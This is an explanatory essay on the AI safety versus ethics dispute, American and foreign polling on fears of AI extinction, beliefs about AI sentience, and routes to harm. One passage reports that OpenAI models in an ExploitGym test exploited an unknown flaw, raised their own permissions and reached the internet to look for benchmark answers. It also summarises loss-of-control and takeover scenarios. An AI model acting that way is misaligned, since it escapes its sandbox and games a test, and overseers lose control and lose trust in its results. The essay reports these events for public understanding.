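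*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers invent probabilities, come from a narrow and privileged group, and have taken over funding and government attention. Some ethics researchers had damaged their careers by raising concerns about algorithms, then saw the companies that ignored them embrace talk of extinction. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophe with insults instead of arguments. They consider it futile to fix biased software while ignoring the risk of losing control of AI. Some also deny that they have more money or influence than ethics researchers.

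Bristow and colleagues trace much of this dispute to differing estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Researchers who think the chance is negligible will regard any money spent on the risk as wasted, even if the donor would never have funded anything else. Those who put the chance at 10% will think extinction deserves more attention than it gets, even if present harms then get less. The two groups could therefore agree on every grant figure and still disagree about whether the spending was a distraction.

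Safety and ethics researchers also have different values. Safety researchers tend to add up benefits to everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worse off. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither. Both groups distrust AI companies' promises and support many of the same rules.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this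 concentration comes from a few people co-authoring a great many papers.

Roytburg and Miller name the distraction argument as one cause of the split but don't test that claim. They used keywords to classify 2,959 papers as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety, so safety had not pushed ethics out of these conferences. This is a small piece of evidence against the distraction argument, and the totals leave out preprints, which safety researchers use a great deal.

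Open hostility is rarer in the papers than in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,536 papers, split about evenly between AI ethics and AI safety, and score how far each one dealt with the other field's ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Such attacks appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The scores involve a good deal of judgement. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed with the model only moderately, but agreed more after reading its reasons.

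Most researchers aren't arguing about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but their fields may still compete for funding. Two groups that never cite each other may apply to the same foundation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding as an open question.

### What would settle the question

There is fairly good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, at least after a brief exposure. Researchers could test whether this finding lasts, and whether it applies to choices as well as opinions, by sending people different news every week for several months and then asking them to divide a sum of money between causes. To test the effect on news coverage, they could count weekly articles on discrimination, fraud and lost jobs and see whether the number dropped when extinction was in the headlines.

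The dispute remains open over money, expertise and law. Settling it would require yearly records of AI grants from all the large funders, showing the purpose of each grant and which applications failed. It would also require data on where researchers went when they changed jobs and how regulators and legislative committees spent their time.

Even complete records would need a comparison, because interest in every kind of AI risk rose after ChatGPT. One approach is to compare funders that took up existential risk with similar funders that did not:

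effect on present harms = change among funders that took it up − change among funders that did not

Suppose funders that took up existential risk raised their spending on present harms from $100 million to $110 million, while other funders raised theirs from $100 million to $130 million. The estimated effect of taking up existential risk would be −$20 million, which is evidence of distraction even though both groups spent more. If the figures were reversed, the estimate would be +$20 million, which is evidence that the two worries support each other. The surge of alarm in September 2026 was sudden enough to allow such a comparison once the next rounds of grants and budgets are public.

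## What the public fears

Most people worry more about other harms from AI than about a sentient machine that kills everyone. In autumn 2026 about a third of Americans saw AI as a serious threat to human survival, while many more worried about hacking, lost jobs and people using AI to do harm. When researchers asked in late 2024 whether any AI was already sentient, fewer than one American in five said yes.

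### How many people fear extinction

Three polls that autumn asked about extinction in different words and got similar results. Public First, a London firm, surveyed Americans online for the news site Politico in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 20% called the risk "significant". Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were "very concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the pollster Ipsos asked about several risks from the growth of AI, and a third of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,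 oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Strong answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 37% | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 38% | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 33% | – |

Journalists mostly reported the larger numbers. Politico's 63% includes 26% who called the risk "moderate", and Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned". One person might call a 30% chance of extinction moderate, and another might say the same of a 2% chance that seemed too high to ignore, so the 63% combines people with very different expectations.

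Some reports claimed more than the polls showed. Landymore (2026) covered the Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but Public First had asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. The Russian site 72news.ru made a plainer mistake in *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, giving 50.8% as the share of Britons who saw such risks, when it was the share who wanted a pause in AI development.

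### How wording changes the result

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Of two people who think extinction very unlikely, one may be very concerned because it would be so terrible, and the other may be "not very concerned" because it is so unlikely. Questions about likelihood avoid this problem but have others. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. A quarter said the same of an alien invasion. Evidently some people who call a catastrophe "somewhat likely" mean little more than that they can imagine it.

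The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The scale had no "somewhat concerned" option, so mildly worried people had to choose between "very" and "not very". This may partly explain why the figure was much higher than Quinnipiac's 38% six months later.

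Questions about whether AI is good or bad show the same effect. In the October poll, which reported only good and bad, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society. Gallup (2026) also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it did more harm than good.

Likewise, whether the public seems to want AI development stopped or merely slowed depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered two main positions, 48% said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many who backed Politico's pause would probably have settled for a slowdown if Politico had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI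 harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The wording of a poll question sometimes makes little difference. In 2023 YouGov split people into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no argument, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

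### Harmful people and harmful machines

Quinnipiac tested the fear of killer machines most directly, by asking whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. The CBS poll found the same order without making people choose. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about what people would do with it.

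Fear for human survival and fear of misuse are compatible, since misuse could also cause extinction. In Quinnipiac's polling, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, but only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents than about misuse. So at least 40% of Americans, more than half of those concerned about survival, were not more concerned about agents.

Extinction also came last among the five risks in the October poll:

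| Possible result of the growth of AI | Americans who saw a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

One would expect this order from people who take present harms seriously, but it doesn't show that they care least about extinction. Someone might worry more about a 10% chance of extinction than about a 90% chance of greater inequality, even though only inequality would count as a "high risk".

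Chapman University in California ranks Americans' fears every year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, in data from spring 2026. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual. The fear that AI would harm the political process came third, and the fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. Fears that it would damage the environment, jobs and personal relationships also ranked in the top 25 or so.

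In the Chapman survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. But in a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users in 2023 were early adopters who may have followed AI news closely, whereas by 2026 they included many ordinary office workers. The surveys also covered different fears, so they don't show that using AI makes people worry less.

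### What changed in 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In May 2026, 71% of respondents to another YouGov survey said AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published in August, found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults' concern was rising.

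These figures cannot be compared with the September ones to measure change, because the questions differ. Our World in Data notes that opinion data on AI are rarely comparable over long periods. A few pollsters have repeated a question, with mixed results.

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. When YouGov asked again that November, the figure was 43%. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults about the same possibility, it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern about extinction seems to have faded after the open letters of 2023, even as AI improved.

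Concern then rose again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share among conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

Other polls from that autumn show a similar divide. In October, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Yet in the Fox News poll, six months before the September warnings, Republicans had been more worried than average about AI taking control of humans. Republicans may have become less worried after President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, or they may have reacted differently to a question about control than to one about extinction. The YouGov figures don't have that problem, but they cover only two dates, so they can't show when liberals changed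 their minds.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, asks Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" and counts how many name AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. Because the question doesn't mention AI, respondents can't simply be agreeing with the pollster, so this is good evidence that the link between AI and extinction has become more familiar. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error on the latest rise is roughly seven points either way, so a real increase is likely but could be small. The surveys also don't measure how likely people think extinction is, since even someone who thinks humanity is safe must name three causes.

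That survey took place before Coxon resigned. The evidence for a further jump in September is weaker. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is around four points, larger than the three-point rise. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely moved since March. Gallup's figure for "more harm than good" did rise from 31% to 39%, but that was before the September warnings, and it only returned to about its 2023 level.

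Stable opinions about AI in everyday life don't rule out a surge in fear of extinction, because the two can change separately. To measure such a surge, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September.

### Outside the United States

Public First also put its questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. In each of the six countries, including the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The American figure for those who thought it almost certain was unusually high, at 17% against an average of 12%. Support for a pause was similar everywhere, from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain.

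In December 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom, and 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Quinnipiac found a similar share (73%) in America nine months later, but more Americans were very concerned (38% compared with 29%). Since 2016 YouGov has also asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first year, and YouGov (2023) reported a sudden rise of ten points after the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement.

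As in America, fear of AI in Britain is largely about the economy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and half expected the effects to be worse than a normal recession. One in five thought AI would cause civil unrest.

### How many people think AI is sentient

The Sentience Institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) has asked Americans about sentient AI since 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reports that in 2023, 18.8% said that some AI was already sentient and 39% weren't sure. The answers were almost the same in November and December 2024, when 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. The share who thought some AI was sentient had not grown as chatbots became more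 fluent, but it still could, because so many people were undecided.

More people expect sentient AI in the future. In the 2024 survey, 35% thought it was possible and 25% thought it wasn't. The median American in 2023 expected it within five years, according to the Sentience Institute. But the answers depend on how the question is asked. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study by Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola in which people imagined interacting with a particular future AI system. 44% said it could never have feelings, 31% were uncertain and 25% thought it might. People who made abstract predictions about future AI in another survey were less sceptical. People may find it easier to believe that some future machine will have feelings than that the specific one they are imagining will.

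Most Americans who feared in 2023 that AI would cause human extinction evidently did not believe that it could already feel. In that year's AIMS survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 18.8% thought AI was already sentient. Even if everyone who thought AI was sentient also feared extinction, they would make up only about two-fifths of those who feared it. The comparison is rough because the Sentience Institute surveyed two samples that year. Some of the people who feared extinction may have been thinking of a future system that could feel.

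Belief in sentience may still add to fear. In the Sentience Institute's experiments with descriptions of AI, calling a system sentient sometimes, but not always, made people see it as more threatening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) suggests that people who read that an AI is sentient also assume that it acts independently, and that the assumed independence is what frightens them. The evidence comes from an exploratory analysis, which cannot confirm this explanation. If the explanation is right, the word "sentient" makes a warning more frightening by implying that the AI acts independently, which the writer could have stated directly.

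People show little concern about AI sentience for the machine's own sake. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked about 16 concerns over AI, suffering by AI systems came last by a clear margin.

These results depend on where the respondents were recruited. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same AIMS questions to 1,099 people from a nationally representative panel and 1,510 from Prolific, the website that Hoes and Gilardi used for their experiments on distraction. The Prolific group was more liberal, had more experience with AI and saw less risk in it. Only 11% of that group believed that sentient AI existed. Most of the differences between the two samples remained after adjusting for age, politics and experience with AI.

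The Existential Risk Observatory also recruits through Prolific, so its 34% may be wrong for the country. The rise it found is more trustworthy than the 34% itself, provided that the people on Prolific haven't changed much. But if liberals have become much more worried about extinction, a sample with too many liberals will exaggerate the rise.

### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Many Americans fear AI but don't trust the AI company leaders who warn them about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of respondents were both concerned and distrustful.

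Public distrust of AI executives counts against the idea that people simply accept what famous executives say. The warnings may still have had an effect, because people can dislike executives and believe them on one subject. About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a theory popular with critics. Many people apparently think the executives are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

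Americans have had a low opinion of AI companies for some time. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 23% trusted them. Three years later, 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup research reported by Semafor. In an earlier CBS News poll about why companies were encouraging people to use AI, large majorities said the main reasons included wanting more power and wanting to replace human workers.

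The distrust comes with strong support for outside control. In September, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. People can support such standards because they fear extinction, hacking or bad medical advice, so their agreement on the standards isn't evidence that they fear the same danger.

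### Concern and priority

People who tell pollsters that AI is a grave danger may rarely think about it otherwise. In the AIMS survey, 72.4% of Americans agreed that AI safety was among the most important issues. The question didn't make them choose between issues, so they could have said the same about health care or crime.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS 2026) asked people in June to name the important issues facing the country. The most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%). Yet 38% of the same people thought AI brought more risks than benefits, and only 13% thought the reverse. The survey came before the summer's events, so AI may have become more important to people since. Some of the answers may also reflect worries about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "the economy".

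Americans also give more practical answers when they have to pick their biggest worry about AI. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts, and 21% chose lost jobs.

Electricity, noise and land are also the issues people can most easily act on. By October, 66% of Americans opposed building new data centres, and 72% opposed one in their own community. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so at least half of the opponents must have had other reasons. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed a local data centre, but the parties differed considerably over extinction.

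According to the same poll, data centres were a key issue for the midterm elections of 3 November. A poll taken before the elections can't show how many people voted with AI in mind, and a candidate who opposed a data centre could have won support from people who had never thought about superintelligence. Voters who did fear extinction had no obvious party to choose. When asked which party they trusted to handle AI, 26% of Americans said the Democrats, 19% said the Republicans and 49% said neither.

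Pollsters at The Argument, an American magazine, warned that an issue can suddenly become urgent when a theoretical danger becomes real. They gave the example of abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to it would be unpopular, but not how much Republicans would be hurt in the 2022 elections after the Supreme Court ended that right. The low priority people give AI today is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote after a disaster.

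Using chatbots is weak evidence that people's fear of AI is insincere. SmarterArticles finds it strange that people can read that AI may kill them and then ask a chatbot to draft an email, and notes that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found the tools at least somewhat helpful. But one person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and does almost nothing to slow AI down. A commuter who worries about the climate may keep driving to work for the same reason. A better test would be whether people are willing to pay higher taxes for AI inspectors or vote against their preferred party over AI.

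## What a fuller debate would have to cover

People who dislike the AI debate often ask for more nuance. That is hard to act on, because a journalist can quote a dozen opinions and still leave readers unable to judge any of them. It is easier to check whether a warning, or a dismissal of one, answers six questions:

- By what route would the harm come?
- How likely is it, and how soon?
- Who would bear it?
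- What evidence would change the speaker's mind?
- Who decides what to do?
- What does each remedy cost?

Jacob Coxon's thread gave a date for the danger and suggested a remedy, but didn't explain how AI would end humanity. He later wrote on X that he needed to "work on" that explanation, and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Both the date and the remedy depend on how the harm would happen. For example, limiting who can download a powerful model might keep it from terrorists, but wouldn't stop the company that built it from losing control of it.

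### Routes to harm

Misuse is the easiest route to picture. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal for research to enhance mutations that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. To cause a disaster, a malicious user would still have had to make the virus in a laboratory, produce enough of it and release it before health authorities could respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the physical obstacles still hold people back.

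AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm, if a system fails or people rely on it too much. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who used AI for several months to help them find tumours, and were then about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it than they had been before. If a software update made a hospital's AI system miss one kind of tumour, doctors who would once have noticed it might miss it too. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

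Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The attack on Hugging Face partly met all three. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse requests. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves wider permissions and reached a machine with internet access. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions.

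The models escaped from a test, but OpenAI could still switch them off, so it had not permanently lost control. For that to happen, the models would also have had to keep running somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach. In the tests from before December 2025 that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

Concentration of power means that a few people use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. For example, a president who wanted to cancel an election would need soldiers, police officers and tax officials to go along with it, and many of them might refuse. If AI systems did most of their work and took orders from one office, the president would need far fewer people's consent. Nothing in this example malfunctions, so preventing misalignment would not solve the problem, and more obedient AI would make it worse.

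### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The remaining route is a slow erosion of human influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which come from a sudden, overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms until society can no longer withstand a shock. Her accumulative scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights. These are mostly the harms that critics of extinction talk want people to discuss.

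*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any single great advance in AI. Companies in a country might replace workers one job at a time because AI is cheaper. Wages would shrink, and the government would come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Workers could no longer win concessions by striking, because the economy would run without them. Officials would use AI to draft laws and decide cases, and citizens would find it harder to influence the laws or the decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path that leads to people without work being unable to afford to survive. This could happen without any AI system having goals of its own, and each replacement could look sensible to the manager who makes it.

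A remedy for a sudden catastrophe may be useless against a gradual one. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A shutdown might stop an AI agent in the middle of an attack. But in a gradual catastrophe, hospitals and food suppliers might already depend on the system by the time people wanted to shut it down.

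Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts of gradual risk both describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but leave out the resistance that would normally slow that feedback. Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology does.

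American politics in 2026 supports his view, since most people opposed having a data centre in their community even when AI was far from taking over the economy. But people can resist effectively only while companies and governments still need them. The gradual scenarios are therefore more plausible if AI spreads in ways that few people notice, or if people object only after they have lost their bargaining power.

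### What extinction would require

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how AI could kill every human being. They expected to find no scenario in which it was conclusively a threat of extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether one would try. Vermeer gives their results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

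| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads |
| Engineered pandemic | Plausibly | A combination of germs might kill nearly everyone they reached, but isolated communities would have to die too |
| Ordinary global warming | No | Survivors could move as far as the poles |
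| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Plausibly | A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable |

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it.

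Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system wouldn't need to kill everyone quickly. Once it controlled the world, it could use simple methods and take as long as it liked, as governments have done in genocides. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated survivors. But it assumes the system has already taken control and can run without human help, which are the hardest parts of Vermeer's list.

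Vermeer also set a stricter test than the usual definition of existential risk. If a nuclear war left only a few million people alive, in permanent poverty, he would count that as survival, though it could be a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. An AI system with a goal other than extinction, such as making paper clips, might also kill people as a side effect.

Vermeer's study is useful because it identifies things people can monitor. For example, factories that could make dangerous greenhouse gases are easier to inspect than an AI system's intentions. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on these gases and better monitoring of disease, all of which would help even if AI never became dangerous. He opposes shutting AI down because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

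### Jobs

The same questions apply to job losses as to extinction, and there is much more evidence for answering them. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that AI could do or assist with a substantial part of the work in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Those jobs won't necessarily disappear. If AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, a firm may dismiss half its accountants, or it may lower its prices, attract twice as many clients and keep all its accountants.

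Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. Others found that in the most exposed occupations, employment has fallen among young workers since late 2022 but held steady or grown among older ones. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Elsewhere, demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24%.

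These findings are compatible. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 3% of a country's workers and one in ten of them loses their job. Total employment falls by only 0.3%, which job growth in an ordinary good year could offset. National figures can therefore look healthy while graduates in a few fields struggle to find work.

Economists disagree more about the future than about these results. Some expect new kinds of work to replace the jobs AI takes over, as happened with earlier machines, though often after years of hardship for the people displaced. Others expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly every task. The effect on pay and employment also depends on which part of a job AI does. If it handles the hardest parts of bookkeeping, more people can do the job and pay falls. If it handles only the routine entries, the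 remaining work requires more skill, so pay rises but fewer people do it.

Both sides could state in advance what would change their minds. Someone who blames AI for the fall in young people's employment should be less sure if that employment recovers while companies use more AI. Someone who blames a weak economy should reconsider if the fall spreads to older workers in the same occupations but not to workers in other occupations.

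Retraining has had mixed results as a remedy. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic proposed capital accounts, tax incentives, a larger safety net and wage insurance in June 2026. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points at which arguments about AI diverge. They used the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-form interview programme, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise was one of five types:

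- a definition, such as what counts as control
- a current fact
- a forecast
- a claim about causes
- a judgement about what is good or bad

Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with about five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated, and the models filled it in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

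Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. The models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. They judged that nobody could in 82.0% of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 36.9% on jobs and 25.7% on human relationships. Many pairs of people who seem to disagree about jobs could therefore both be right.

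Where conclusions did conflict, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others:

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
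| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The guests talked a lot about current facts but disagreed mainly about what will happen and why. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AI systems will eventually modify themselves, that no complex software stays free of faults forever, and that humanity would get no second chance. An interviewer could usefully ask both how people would recover from a serious failure.

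Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action and about what society owes the people who lose out. Evidence could help settle the first question but not the second. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what a genuine relationship is, but there were too few conclusions on that topic to be sure.

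The guests of one podcast don't represent the public, and some of the conclusions are eight years old. A guest who drew many conclusions also appears in many more pairs than a guest who drew only one. The models filled in unstated premises on the assumption that speakers meant to be coherent, and a speaker might reject those premises. But the study gives good reason to doubt that people disagree about extinction mainly because some care less about humanity.

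### Two pictures of the future

Two works from April 2025 show how different forecasts lead to different policies. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent.

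| Assumption | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| When AI transforms society | Over decades | Within a few years |
| What sets the pace | How fast organisations can change and learn from real use | How fast AI can improve itself |
| Whether greater intelligence brings power | Not by itself, since people can limit what a system may do | Yes, since it can deceive and outplan its overseers |
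| What would help most | Making society better at withstanding failures | Slowing down before people lose control |

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use it. A hospital can't replace its doctors the day a better model comes out, because it has to test the product, train staff and satisfy regulators. Bengio and colleagues cite figures that support this point, with reported use of AI in the United States ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

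An AI company, however, can use a new model for its own research the day the model is finished. Most of the events in *AI 2027* depend on what happens inside one company, so slow adoption by builders and farmers would hardly delay them. The important disagreement is over whether faster research would quickly lead to power in the outside world, or whether the need for experiments, factories and regulatory approval would still slow that down. If companies automated most of their research and their models improved no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A sudden acceleration would support Kokotajlo and his co-authors, at least on the speed of progress.

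### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter about the possibility of automated research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems. It explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" for deliberate pacing. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

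The signatories disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz praised the wording for drawing support from people who would not have backed an immediate slowdown, and noted that it avoided spelling out the existential threats. Like the extinction statement of 2023, the letter gained signatures by leaving things out. But it contained a cause of danger, a reason companies can't solve the problem alone and a specific request, so readers had much more to assess than a list of names.

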